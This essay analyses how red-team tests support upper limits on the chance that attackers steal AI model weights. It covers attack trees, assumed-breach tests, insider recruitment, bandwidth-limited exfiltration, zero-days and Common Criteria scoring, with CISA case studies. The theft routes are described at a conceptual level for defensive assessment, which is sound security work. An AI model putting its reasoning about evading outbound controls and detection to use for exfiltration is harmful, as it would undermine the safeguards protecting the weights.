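The attack tree has four routes. The rules barred zero-days, recruitment and physical entry, so the upper limit on the probability of success for each of those steps is 1. The developer could obtain the limits for the three tested steps from 9, 6 and 14 independent failed attempts, using the formula for repeated failures.

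| Route | Limits on its steps | Limit if the steps are independent | Limit with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, then movement, then outbound controls | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.2 |
| Zero-day foothold, then movement, then outbound controls | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Recruited administrator of the weight servers, then outbound controls | 1, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Physical removal of the storage devices | 1 | 1 | 1 |

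Physical removal avoids all three barriers, so the upper limit on its chance of success is 1. Because the four routes are alternatives, the limit for the whole tree is also 1. After 29 failed attempts, the developer still has no upper limit below 1 on the full attacker's chance of stealing the weights.

The limited attacker can use only the phishing route, so its limit is 0.024 if the steps are independent. Mauw and Oostdijk call this kind of pruning a projection. The analyst keeps only the attacks that meet a condition, which here is that the rules of engagement permit every step.

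Testing the steps separately takes much less work than testing whole campaigns. To reach a limit of 0.024 with complete campaigns, the developer would need 124 failures in a row. But testing separately gives less confidence in the result, because each of the three limits comes from a method that sets the limit too low up to 5 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one is too low could therefore be as high as 15 per cent.

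If the developer replaced the 1s for untested routes with estimates, the figure for the whole tree would no longer be a limit based on tests. It would also barely improve if the physical route were given 0.8, the top of RAND's range for direct physical access by a top state operation.

### Setting the physical route aside

The developer could publish a figure "assuming that nobody removes storage devices from the data centre". This sets the probability of the physical route to zero without testing it, so anyone who repeats the figure should also repeat the assumption.

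The three remaining routes all cross the same outbound controls, so an attacker who cannot defeat those controls cannot use any of them. The chance of defeating the controls is at most 0.2, so the chance of success through the remaining tree is also at most 0.2, whether or not the other steps are independent. The formula for independent alternatives gives a higher limit of 1 − (1 − 0.024)(1 − 0.08)(1 − 0.2), or 0.28, but it does not apply here because the routes share those controls.

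The higher figure comes from counting one barrier three times. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show the same kind of mistake with costs. In their example, an attacker must complete two tasks. Step A (cost 3) or step B (cost 2) completes the first, and step B or step C (cost 4) completes the second. Working up the tree one node at a time gives a minimum cost of 2 + 2 = 4, but the correct minimum is 2 because step B alone completes both tasks.

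A reviewer can avoid the mistake by redrawing the tree so that the outbound controls appear once, joined by AND to all the ways of reaching them. Both trees have the same attack suite, but the formulas for independent steps give 0.28 for the original and 0.2 for the redrawn tree. The values differ because, in these formulas, the rule for AND does not distribute over the rule for OR as multiplication does over addition in *x*(*y* + *z*) = *xy* + *xz*. Mauw and Oostdijk's proof that equivalent trees have equal values requires this property.

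As with repeated tests, the limit of 0.2 must apply to a whole campaign. If it applied to a single attempt, one independent attempt by each of the three routes would raise the campaign's limit to 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 0.49.

### When dividing the tree helps

Dividing an attack tree into tested and untested steps gives a useful upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds if every route includes a tested barrier that still holds after the untested steps have succeeded. If one whole route is untested, the upper limit is 1.

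The routes do not all have to cross the same barrier. Suppose the developer drops its assumption about physical removal and tests the searches at the data centre's doors, and the tests give a limit of 0.1 on the chance of getting a storage device out. Every listed route now crosses either the outbound controls or the doors. A thief must defeat at least one of them, so the limit for the whole tree is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, whether or not the two chances are independent. This limit is higher than 0.2, but it rests on a test of the physical route instead of an assumption that nobody will use it.

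The same reasoning helps a developer decide what to test next. If more phishing tests lowered the first limit from 0.3 to 0.01, the phishing route's limit would fall from 0.024 to 0.0008, but the limit for the tree would stay the same because the recruited administrator does not need a phishing email. Lowering the limit on the outbound controls from 0.2 to 0.1 would take 29 consecutive failed attempts instead of 14, and would lower the limit on every route that crosses those controls.

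A developer that pays for a phishing test every year may therefore be repeating the least useful test on the attack tree. Phishing tests still help keep criminals out, since many criminals have no better way to get in.

### How a tested barrier can still fail

The limit of 0.2 on the probability of getting past the outbound controls holds only for attackers with the red team's tools, and a state might have a zero-day in the software that inspects outgoing traffic. If there is a one in four chance that it does, the limit rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.4. A reviewer who cannot put a limit on that chance has to use 1 as the limit for the controls.

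This problem remains even if the testers are given an early step of the attack. Testers who start with a recruited administrator's access can show whether the outbound controls hold against that access, but they still attack the controls with their own tools.

The untested step may also give an attacker more access than the testers had. The limit of 0.4 on movement comes from testers who began with an ordinary employee's account. A zero-day might give a state control of a machine that engineers use to manage the weight servers, and the state would then need little further movement to reach the weights. The 0.08 in the table was calculated on the assumption that the two footholds are equally useful.

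#### One flaw behind several barriers

A single flaw can defeat several barriers at once. Suppose the developer uses one login system to control both who can reach the weight servers and who can change the outbound controls. Testers who can't exploit a flaw in that system may fail repeatedly at both barriers, which makes the barriers appear separate, but an attacker who can exploit one gets past both.

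Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fire or flood can disable a pump and its backup together. Ferson and colleagues note that if one cause affects every component in a minimal cut set, it can cause the accident by itself. They add that, in practice, common causes can often matter more than random hardware failures. The problem is probably worse in security, because an attacker, unlike a fire, searches for the component that several safeguards share.

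The reviewer should therefore ask what each barrier depends on, including its login system, its supplier and the machines staff use to manage it. If the outbound controls depend on the same login system as everything else, the tree needs a separate route for a flaw in that system. That route has a limit of 1 until someone tests it.

#### The insider who runs the barrier

Recruitment causes a similar problem. In the table, the recruited administrator manages the weight servers but not the outbound controls. If a state recruits the person who manages the controls, that person may be able to switch them off or add an exception for one destination. The route then avoids the barrier, and the limit for the tree goes back to 1.

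A common remedy is to require two people to approve any change. This makes the state's task harder, since it must recruit both of them or deceive the second. But the tree represents getting a change approved as two untested steps joined by AND, each with a limit of 1, and 1 × 1 is still 1. A safeguard can therefore reduce the real risk without reducing the limit that the tests support. The developer can describe the two-person rule as a reason for confidence but should not present it as a test result.

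### How complete attack trees are

All these calculations assume that the tree includes every route. Schneier recommends having someone else add attacks to a draft, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He concedes that there is still "always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

Analysts can easily leave routes out of an attack tree. *Is my attack tree correct?* (2017) observes that security experts usually draw trees by hand and may not know every technical, social and physical aspect of the system. An expert on cloud networks might include many ways to steal a password but overlook the contractor who collects broken disks. According to *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022), the way an analyst breaks an attack into steps has been "justified only by reviews", even though the calculations that follow are formal.

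Reviewers are also poor at noticing what is missing. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students and experienced mechanics fault trees with branches removed, and both groups were largely insensitive to the omissions.

Later experiments asked people to estimate how often each type of fault occurs, with a final category for all other problems. When the researchers removed branches, people should have added the missing share to that category, but they added too little. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who know more about the subject are more accurate but still do not adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and concluded that a major cause is availability, the tendency to judge causes that come to mind easily as more likely. A reviewer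 who has just studied a diagram of four routes will probably think of those four and underestimate the rest.

#### What happens when people draw trees

Better instructions help analysts find more attacks. In *A Manual for Attack Trees*, Sonderen (2019) gave 12 people who knew a university water-sports building 20 minutes to draw an attack tree for stealing a new fridge from its kitchen. Half had a basic explanation of attack trees and half had a fuller manual. The second group's trees had about twice as many nodes, but the trees' quality varied widely, even among people with the same instructions.

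After revising the manual, Sonderen asked another 22 people to draw one tree with the basic version and then one with the fuller version. The second trees had 61 per cent more nodes. Practice may account for some of the increase, and a node is not always a new attack, but people who knew the place well had still left out a good deal the first time.

Published attack trees are small. The 60 that Sonderen examined had an average of 23.7 nodes, including the headings. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018) says that hand-made trees rarely have more than 100 nodes, because people soon find larger ones incomprehensible. RAND lists 38 attack vectors for weight theft, even before they are combined into routes. A complete tree for a large AI developer might therefore be too big for anyone to check by eye.

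Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, tested 25 people on trees that show defences as well as attacks, and found that the participants understood the trees well. It was the first study to provide such evidence, although people had been using attack trees for a quarter of a century. But a reader can understand every node of a tree without noticing that a branch is missing.

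#### Different trees for the same attack

Analysts also draw the same attack in different ways. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) surveyed more than 30 related methods. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) argues that these methods lack a common foundation and that people interpret the parts of a tree differently. One analyst may use "phishing foothold" to mean sending a convincing email, and another may use it to mean obtaining a working account. An upper limit on the success rate estimated from tests of obtaining an account would be far too low for sending the email.

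*How hard can it be?* (2024) shows that analysts can build several trees from the record of a single campaign in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The simplest approach is to treat every technique in the record as a necessary step, but some entries overlap. The record for the Wocao campaign, for example, lists both "valid accounts" and "domain accounts", although the second is a type of the first. If an analyst gave each a limit of 0.3 and multiplied them, the result would be 0.09, but the two entries are really one step with a limit of 0.3. A reviewer should look for such duplicates because each one makes the defence look stronger than it is.

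#### Computer-generated trees

Software can search for attack routes more thoroughly than a person. According to *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023), some programs can systematically explore combinations of attacks and system behaviour, which provides a mathematical assurance of completeness. The assurance covers only what is in the system model the program is given. If the model includes servers and network links but no employees, the program will never produce a route that begins with bribing one.

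Software can also collect ideas for attacks from outside the company. *SynAT* (2026) describes a program that builds attack trees from online discussions. Analysts at Huawei reviewed 121 of these trees and accepted 102. They rejected six because they were hard to understand and 13 because the company's security knowledge base already contained the attacks. If a large company's knowledge base lacked most of these attacks, a reviewer should not assume that an AI developer's list is complete.

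Two teams could also draw trees of the same system separately and compare them. Any route that only one team found would suggest that there are others neither team found. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes a similar comparison in the nuclear industry, in which ten teams analysed the same set of problems in a German reactor's backup water supply and the organisers compared their results.

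#### Counting exits instead of attacks

A cautious reviewer could add one branch to cover every attack that nobody has thought of. That branch's limit would have to be 1, so the tree's limit would also be 1, and no red team could lower it.

A barrier around the weights can solve this problem. An unlisted attack doesn't invalidate the limit of 0.2 if the attacker still has to get the data past the outbound controls, so only routes that avoid those controls matter. The reviewer can therefore ask for every way the weights could leave, rather than an endless list of ways into the company.

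The second list is much shorter. It includes network links, removable disks, backups, broken hardware on its way to a supplier, and any copies that a cloud provider or business partner holds. It may still be incomplete, but a missing exit is easier to look for than an attack nobody has thought of, because the reviewer can check the list against inventories and network diagrams.

### Barriers that do not depend on skill

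Most barriers stop only attackers below a certain level of skill. An employee who recognises a clumsy phishing email may believe a better one, and a server that resists known attacks may be compromised through a zero-day. A physical limit, however, holds regardless of the attacker's skill.

Such a limit is possible because the weights are large. RAND notes that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, and expects leading models to grow substantially. A model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building.

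Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabits a second. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so even a highly skilled attacker would need at least 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, to copy the weights out over that link.

| Data to send | At 10 megabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours |
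| 0.5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |

The second row is there because a thief may be able to shrink the files first. Storing each number with less precision could cut them to a quarter of their size, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. A thief who finds several links can also split the files among them, so the limit has to apply to the total data going out across all links.

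A limited red team can provide much better evidence about this kind of barrier. The developer needed 14 failed attempts to show that an attacker has at most a 20 per cent chance of evading the outbound controls, and that result might not apply to a state. A tester can show that the link carries no more than 10 megabits a second by sending a large file and timing it. This result also applies to a state, unless the state subverts the limit itself.

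A slow link only delays a theft, so the developer also has to notice the transfer before it finishes. If the defenders have a 10 per cent chance of noticing it on any given day, a thief has about a 14 per cent chance of finishing the 18.5 days undetected. If a more careful thief reduces the daily chance of being noticed to 1 per cent, the chance of finishing undetected is 83 per cent. A thief's skill does not change how long the transfer takes, but it does affect the chance of detection, so a red team that used noisy tools will have overestimated that chance.

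If the bandwidth limit is a software setting, an administrator or an intruder with a zero-day may be able to raise it. At 1 gigabit a second, the same files could be copied out in an afternoon. The tree then needs another untested route, and the upper limit for the whole tree returns to 1.

The developer could instead enforce the limit with a separate device that nobody can reconfigure over the network. To change the limit, an attacker would have to get to the device, replace it, or tamper with it before delivery. An assumption that no attacker gains physical access to the data centre would cover the first two routes but not tampering before delivery, so the reviewer would still have to ask where the developer bought the device.

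## Putting excluded attacks back into the test

An attack tree can give a useful limit even when nobody has tested an attacker's early steps, as long as a later barrier has been tested. If that barrier lies behind a bribe or a zero-day, a developer can test it by giving the testers whatever the bribe or zero-day would have gained an attacker. Security testers call this an assumed-breach test. It reproduces much of the excluded vector's effect without anyone breaking the law.

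### How an assumed-breach test works

The developer first chooses an excluded step from the tree, preferably one with only one or two barriers after it. In the example, that could be recruiting an administrator of the weight servers, because the outbound controls are then the only remaining barrier to theft.

The developer then grants the result of the step, which depends on the vector.

| Excluded vector | What the developer can grant |
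|---|---|
| Zero-day | Control of the machine that the flaw would have exposed |
| Implant | A small computer connected inside the network, or altered code on one server |
| Close access | An hour alone with a server, or a device left in the machine room |
| Recruitment | A real employee's access, including the laptop, badge and permissions |

Once the testers are granted access, they attack everything beyond it at full strength. If they spend four weeks trying to get in and are granted access in the fifth, the inner barriers have been tested for only one week.

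The report should then state its finding as conditional on the access the testers were given. In the example, it might read, "Given the permissions of one administrator of the weight servers, six testers working for five weeks did not get the weights past the outbound controls." In the attack tree, the granted step keeps its limit of 1, and the result counts only towards the limit on the outbound controls.

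In the earlier three-case example, a failed assumed-breach test can raise the probability that the weights are safe from the full attacker above 0.10, which no failed attack under the original rules could do. Suppose that testers with suitable grants have a 60 per cent chance of succeeding if only the full attacker can win, and still have an 80 per cent chance if the limited attacker can. Their failure then raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.15. But if the grants reproduce so little of a state's means that the 60 per cent chance should be 20 per cent, their failure raises the probability to just under 0.10. The value of the test therefore depends on how realistic the grants are.

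### Leg-ups and white cards

European bank tests formally allow the grant, which the ECB calls a leg-up. The firm may give the testers access to a system, a network or a device, or information about how something works. Testers can ask for a leg-up when they run out of time, know too little about the business, or cannot get past the firm's defences, and no other reasonable way forward exists. The firm's control team and the authority's test manager must both agree.

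The test plan has to describe the likely leg-ups, including who will provide each one and by what deadline. The deadlines keep the testers from spending the whole exercise trying to gain initial access.

Only one of those three reasons for a leg-up reflects well on the firm. If the testers needed help because they ran out of time, the barrier they faced may have been weak. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the final report to list any leg-ups, along with the targets the testers did and did not reach. Those lists provide most of the information for a conditional finding, but a reviewer should also ask why the testers needed each leg-up.

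In military exercises, controllers can use a cruder method called a "white card", which declares that an attack has succeeded without anyone carrying it out. For example, a card might say that a headquarters has lost its email. Commanders then have to practise coping with the loss. But because nobody has actually broken in, a white card provides no evidence about whether the defenders would notice an intruder or where the intruder could go next.

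The Pentagon has simulated or limited the effects of attacks in its tests partly because real effects are dangerous. In its fiscal 2016 report, DOT&E wrote that exercise and network authorities seldom allowed fully representative cyber-attacks. It suggested that cyber ranges, isolated environments built for testing, might be the only acceptable place for red teams to carry out a state's attacks without holding back. An AI developer could build a copy of its weight servers, fill it with dummy files of the right size and let the testers crash it. The copy would probably lack the forgotten passwords and old accounts that build up on a real network, so the developer would still need to test the original, but more gently.

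### What CISA's testers found inside

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests organisations on request and occasionally publishes the results. None of the tests described here involved an AI developer, but they show what can happen once testers get past the outer defences.

The most useful case is from August 2026. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) describes how CISA's team sent deceptive emails to a water organisation and persuaded three people to click a link. The defenders isolated the three computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. If the test had ended there, the organisation could have announced that the attack had failed.

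Instead, staff who knew about the test gave the team a machine with the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the emails. From that machine, the testers reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that they took full control of the domain (the system that manages accounts and permissions) and could open every employee's mailbox. The defenders caught them again at a gateway to the network that runs the physical equipment. The testers' software had already failed to run there because the gateway had no outbound internet connection.

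CISA tested a government organisation at the same time using similar techniques, and its defenders never noticed. The testers checked this by reading the security staff's email. Starks explains that alerts about the intrusion had arrived, but thousands of false alarms hid them.

In early 2023, a healthcare organisation had a similar experience to the water organisation, though in a penetration test. The journalist McKeon reports that CISA spent a week testing from outside and found no significant or exploitable conditions in the externally available systems, then spent a week on the internal network. According to HIPAA Journal, the internal network had flaws that an attacker who got inside could have used to take over the whole domain.

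The table adds three tests in which CISA's team found its own way in.

| Organisation | Starting point | When the defenders noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | Outside | Never, even when the testers tried to provoke a response | Reached computers connected to two sensitive systems, but neither system |
| Federal agency, 2023 | Outside | Not before CISA told them, five months in | Full control of the domain, and access to a partner organisation |
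| Healthcare organisation, 2023 | Outside for a week, then inside | Not reported | Nothing significant from outside; flaws inside that allowed full control of the domain |
| A second infrastructure operator | Outside | Mostly after CISA reported the way in | Full control of the domain and some sensitive systems, but no path to industrial equipment |
| Government organisation, 2026 | Outside | Never | Full control of the domain, business systems and cloud services |
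| Water organisation, 2026 | Outside, then a granted machine | 2 to 20 minutes at first; later at the gateway | Full control of the domain, business systems and cloud services, but not the physical equipment |

The 2022 test was a failed attack by the usual definition, since the team reached neither of its two targets. CISA (2023) reports that a login prompt blocked a route to one system, and that the team ran out of time before it could try a seemingly viable plan for the other. Someone who read only the verdict would wrongly credit the operator with successfully defending both.

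At the second infrastructure operator, the team's phishing emails failed. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* reports that the team got in through a program for running commands on a web server, which an earlier security test had left behind. About two weeks later, the team controlled a server that managed the domain. If the earlier testers had removed the program, CISA might have needed to be given access to find out how weak the inner defences were.

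CISA chooses which tests to publish, and all of these organisations probably spend less on protecting their secrets than a leading AI developer, so we can't use the results to estimate how often such attacks succeed. But in the healthcare and water cases, the inner defences failed after the outer ones had held. That is a good reason to ask for an assumed-breach test before being reassured by a failed attack on the perimeter.

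According to CISA, a fault in one of the testers' tools sent 8 gigabytes of data across the federal agency's network in a single afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. Stealing two terabytes of model weights at that rate would take 250 afternoons, so a developer would have many more chances to notice. It would still need monitoring that reacts to this kind of traffic, and it can check this with little effort by asking testers to send dummy files.

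### Long operations and short tests

Granting testers access saves them time, but some state attacks depend on months of covert observation. DOT&E therefore organised existing Pentagon red teams into a Persistent Cyber Opposing Force, which attacks military networks over long periods. US Pacific Command and Northern Command signed standing rules that let it operate all year instead of only during exercises.

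DOT&E reported that these operations found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed. This was not a controlled comparison. The long operations also came later and were more realistic, so their length may not explain all of the difference. DOT&E was also assessing a programme it had created. The result still fits the earlier point that many small attacks are not equivalent to one large attack. A developer that has passed a five-week test every year for ten years should not assume that a year-long operation would find nothing new.

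Grants are also more useful in long operations. Testers who receive an ordinary employee's laptop in January can learn the company's habits, wait for an administrator to make a mistake and try again in June. With standing rules, defenders can't prepare for a test by being more alert in the week it begins.

### How a grant can understate the real attack

Developers tend to give the red team access that is easy to grant, such as an ordinary account, but a zero-day may give an attacker much more, including control of the software that logs user activity. The developer should therefore grant the most access that the excluded vector could plausibly provide, and state exactly what was granted when reporting the conditional finding.

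The defenders may also notice the grant being set up. If a new administrator account appears, an alert analyst may guess that a test is under way. It is safer to use an existing machine and account whose owner has agreed to keep quiet. At the water organisation, the defenders had just dealt with three intrusions when the team received its machine, so they were presumably more watchful than usual.

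Sometimes the developer relaxes the defence as well. At the second infrastructure operator, the defenders cut off the team's access to all but four machines. The team and its contacts then agreed that the defenders would report what they saw but not block it. Anything the testers achieved afterwards depended on the defenders not responding. But because nobody was trying to stop them, their failure to find a path to the industrial equipment is better evidence for the barrier protecting it than it would have been if the defenders had kept blocking them.

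A test that grants the red team only one foothold misses attacks that need two. At the federal agency, CISA's team used a known flaw to enter a group of servers and took complete control of them, but it lacked the passwords to cross into the Windows network. If the agency had granted only that foothold, it might have seen the attack fail and been reassured. The team got into the Windows network separately with a deceptive email, and later proved that an intruder could move between the servers and that network unnoticed.

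Four excluded vectors have 15 possible combinations, and testing each combination for five weeks would take 75 weeks. A developer can save most of that time by granting testers all four vectors at once. If the testers still fail, they would presumably have failed with fewer. If they succeed, the developer can withdraw the vectors one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

An insider's knowledge is the hardest thing to give testers. A tester with an administrator's permissions does not know which alerts the night shift ignores, who approves requests without reading them, or where an engineer left an old copy of the weights. In the 2022 test, CISA's team had to use diagrams on an employee's computer to work out how one target was connected, and ran out of time. A recruited administrator would have known this at the start. The developer can give testers some of this knowledge by having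 a real administrator brief them, or work alongside them as a volunteer. But a loyal employee may never have thought about how to steal the weights, and so may leave out the most useful facts.

Granting testers access can also overstate an attack. The water organisation's defenders had caught the real intrusions within 20 minutes, but the testers continued from a granted machine as if the defenders had not. Their later actions are therefore good evidence about what a stealthier attacker could do, but poor evidence about those particular emails.

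### When testers can use fresh zero-days

As an alternative to a grant, the developer can let the testers look for new zero-days. The agency keeps its zero-days secret because it would otherwise lose a valuable tool, but commercial testers who find a flaw for this purpose can report it to the vendor afterwards and lose nothing.

The ECB already allows this kind of work in its test plans, which may include a "Scenario X" in which the testers use their own research and tools to build attacks they expect in future but nobody has yet seen.

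The search is feasible if the developer can give the testers a copy of the software to study, and if the licence and the law allow it. The testers should try any exploit on a replica before using it on a live system. Everyone must also agree beforehand on who will tell the vendor, and when. The testers can't study software that runs only on a cloud provider's machines unless the provider consents.

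Time used to be the main obstacle. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that the median time to turn a flaw into a working exploit was 22 days. In a five-week test, that would leave 13 days to find the flaw and use the exploit.

### From rare zero-days to cheap ones

The same report shows why a stock of zero-days was a lasting advantage in 2017. The exploits and the flaws behind them stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter stayed secret for less than about a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given stock. If a state held ten flaws in a developer's software, and each independently had that chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten would still be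 secret a year later was 56 per cent.

Those figures are now out of date. In 2026, AI systems cheaply found large numbers of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. A small team can now attempt work during an ordinary test that used to require a scarce specialist.

Tests can therefore include more attacks. Cost is a weaker reason to bar zero-days than it was when RAND used $500,000 as its illustrative price for a browser exploit. If the testers have AI tools that can search the developer's own code and the open-source software it depends on, a reviewer should regard a blanket ban as a choice. The developer can fix whatever the testers find, so the search makes the weights safer and the test more realistic.

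Cheap AI searches have also given more attackers access to zero-days. In RAND's 2024 scores, an amateur had at most a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, and a lone professional had 20 to 40 per cent. Both figures have presumably risen since. A test that excludes zero-days still supports the same claim about attackers without them, but those attackers now make up a smaller share of the people who might try to steal the weights.

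Which consequence matters more depends on the attacker. Against criminals, a developer that searches its own software and installs fixes quickly may benefit overall, because it can remove many of the flaws that their tools would find. A state's stock of flaws is harder to eliminate, and one remaining flaw may be enough for an attack. Suppose AI searches raise the yearly chance of disclosure from 5.7 to 50 per cent for each of the ten flaws a state holds. The state can expect to lose five of them in a year, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it keeps at least one. Even if it finds no more, the chance that it still has at least one after three years is 74 per cent.

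The flaws that survive are disproportionately the ones that publicly available AI tools miss, so testers who use those tools will miss them too. A failed attack with AI-found zero-days is therefore stronger evidence about attackers with similar tools than about a state with better ones. This evidence also goes out of date quickly because next year's tools may find flaws that this year's missed, which is a reason to put an expiry date on any claim based on it.

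### What a test still cannot include

Testers still may not actually recruit or coerce employees, a limit written into the contracts for European bank tests. Giving testers an administrator's access can show what a recruited administrator could do, but not how likely an administrator is to accept a bribe. To measure that, the testers would have to offer real employees a bribe they believed was genuine, and employees who had consented to the experiment would know it was not.

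Coercion raises the same problem, because a threat works only if the victim believes it. Testing either one without consent would do the harm that led testers to exclude it.

A developer can still make its security depend less on whether any one administrator can be recruited. Suppose that 12 administrators could each copy the weights without help, and that a state has a 5 per cent chance of recruiting any one of them, independently of the others. If it can approach all 12 safely, it has a 46 per cent chance of recruiting at least one. Cutting the number of administrators with this access to three reduces that chance to 14 per cent. No permissible test can confirm the 5 per cent guess, but a reviewer can check how many administrators have this access.

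Other companies' networks are difficult to include for legal reasons. CISA's team moved from the federal agency's network onto a machine at a partner organisation. CISA notes that advanced attackers value such routes, but testers rarely examine them because of network ownership, legal agreements and secretive vendors. An AI developer shares data and access with cloud providers, equipment suppliers and contractors. It can ask them to join the test, as European banks sometimes do with their technology suppliers. If a supplier refuses, the developer can give the testers the same access to its systems that the supplier has, but the test will not cover any copy of the weights on the supplier's machines.

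## How other fields state resistance to a limited attacker

A lawful test will always exclude some attacks, so a developer that reports a failed attack has to say which attacker the result applies to. Product certifiers, testers of safes, cryptographers and nuclear regulators also specify the attacker their claims cover, much as RAND ties each security level to a class of attacker. The methods in these four fields are decades old, so people have had time to learn how they can be misread.

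### Common Criteria: a score for each attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products such as smartcards and firewalls. A manufacturer chooses a level of resistance to claim, and an approved laboratory looks for attacks that would contradict the claim. Under the current edition of the evaluation method, *CEM:2022*, the laboratory scores an attack by adding points for five things the attacker needs.

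Suppose a developer wants to buy a network device that limits how fast data can leave its weight servers. The laboratory finds two ways to turn the limit off, a quick attack and a slow one. Both need an expert with an ordinary laptop and a manual that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement. The quick attack takes three weeks, including a few hours with the device, and the slow one takes six weeks, including two with the device.

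| Factor | Range of points | Quick attack | Slow attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and use it | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | 4 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (none) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (needs at least a month's access) | 1 | 4 |
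| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of specially made tools) | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **14** | **20** |

The total determines which of the five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the manufacturer can still claim.

| Score of a working attack | Attacker needed | Levels the manufacturer can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
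| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

If the manufacturer wants AVA_VAN.4, only the quick attack disqualifies the device. The laboratory can know that the slow attack works and still pass the device, recording the flaw as a "residual vulnerability" that only a stronger attacker could exploit. The laboratory may also never find such a flaw, because evaluators don't have to test for attacks above the claimed level, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022).

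The two attacks differ by only three weeks of work and some extra access, and the points are approximate. Common Criteria describes them as "not mathematically proven" and warns that several flaws, each hard to exploit alone, may be easier to exploit together. The scoring is debatable even in its own worked example, where a system accepts codes of four to six digits and allows 60 guesses an hour. An attacker would need about 42 hours on average to guess a four-digit code. The example gives this attack 1 point, although the scoring table appears to give at least 2 (one for the time and one for easy access). The discrepancy doesn't change the result, since a product with such a flaw would fail at every level.

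A product can get the highest certificate and still be vulnerable to an attack that needs more than six months and experts in several fields, because that attack scores 27, above the certificate's limit, even without counting equipment. RAND's top two classes of state operation have that much time and far more people. The scores can also overstate how hard an attack is for a state. An attack that relies on a closely guarded design document gets 11 points for knowledge, but an intelligence service that has recruited one of the engineers may get the document easily.

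A certificate covers one version of the product, in assumed surroundings, against attacks up to a stated difficulty. The part of the evaluation that assesses resistance to attack also excludes weaknesses in the encryption algorithms themselves. The "evaluation assurance level", such as EAL6, mostly describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, but buyers often look at it instead of these limits and take a higher number to mean a stronger product.

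### A certified chip that failed

In 2018 Germany's information-security office certified an Infineon security chip, the M7893 B11, with several optional software libraries, including version 1.03.006 of the elliptic-curve cryptography library (BSI, 2018). The YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts, contains this chip and library version. Chips in the family held certificates at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis. BSI (2020) cites a confidential Infineon document on resistance to attackers with high attack potential.

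*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to copy the secret signing key out of a YubiKey. The time the chip took for one calculation varied slightly with the secret numbers involved, and a probe held near the chip could pick up the differences. An attacker needed a few minutes with the opened device and about a day of computing afterwards. The basic equipment cost about €10,000, and Roche also used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000. The flaw had been in Infineon's products for 14 years and had gone undetected in about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels.

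Was this attack too difficult for the certificate to cover? Smartcards and similar chips have their own scoring tables, which give separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it. In the draft published as ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, a product resists "High" attackers only if every working attack scores at least 31. A rough score for Roche's attack is 22:

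| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 (over a month) | 3 (under a day) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 2 (proficient) |
| Equipment | 3 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **9** |

Finding the attack might also have taken more than four months (1 more point), experts in several fields (2 more) and a practice chip that is not freely available (2 more). That would raise the total to 27, still below 31. The evaluators therefore probably missed an attack that the certificate should have covered. On the general table, however, the attack scores about 30 if the full two years of Roche's project, including its long pauses, count as elapsed time. That score is "Beyond High", so the attack would not contradict a certificate at any level.

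If the 80 evaluations had been independent attempts, the formula for repeated failures would have put the next attempt's chance of success at no more than 3.7 per cent. But the laboratories were examining related products with similar methods, so they could all miss the same thing. They also had the source code, which Roche did not. Roche worked out the calculation by studying a different card that had a similar chip and let users choose the secret key.

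Certificates also change in ways that a buyer can miss. The title of BSI (2022), a later certificate for the same chip, no longer lists the elliptic-curve library, although YubiKeys kept using the library until May 2024. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that after Roche's discovery, BSI issued three new certificates for other Infineon chips with updated software.

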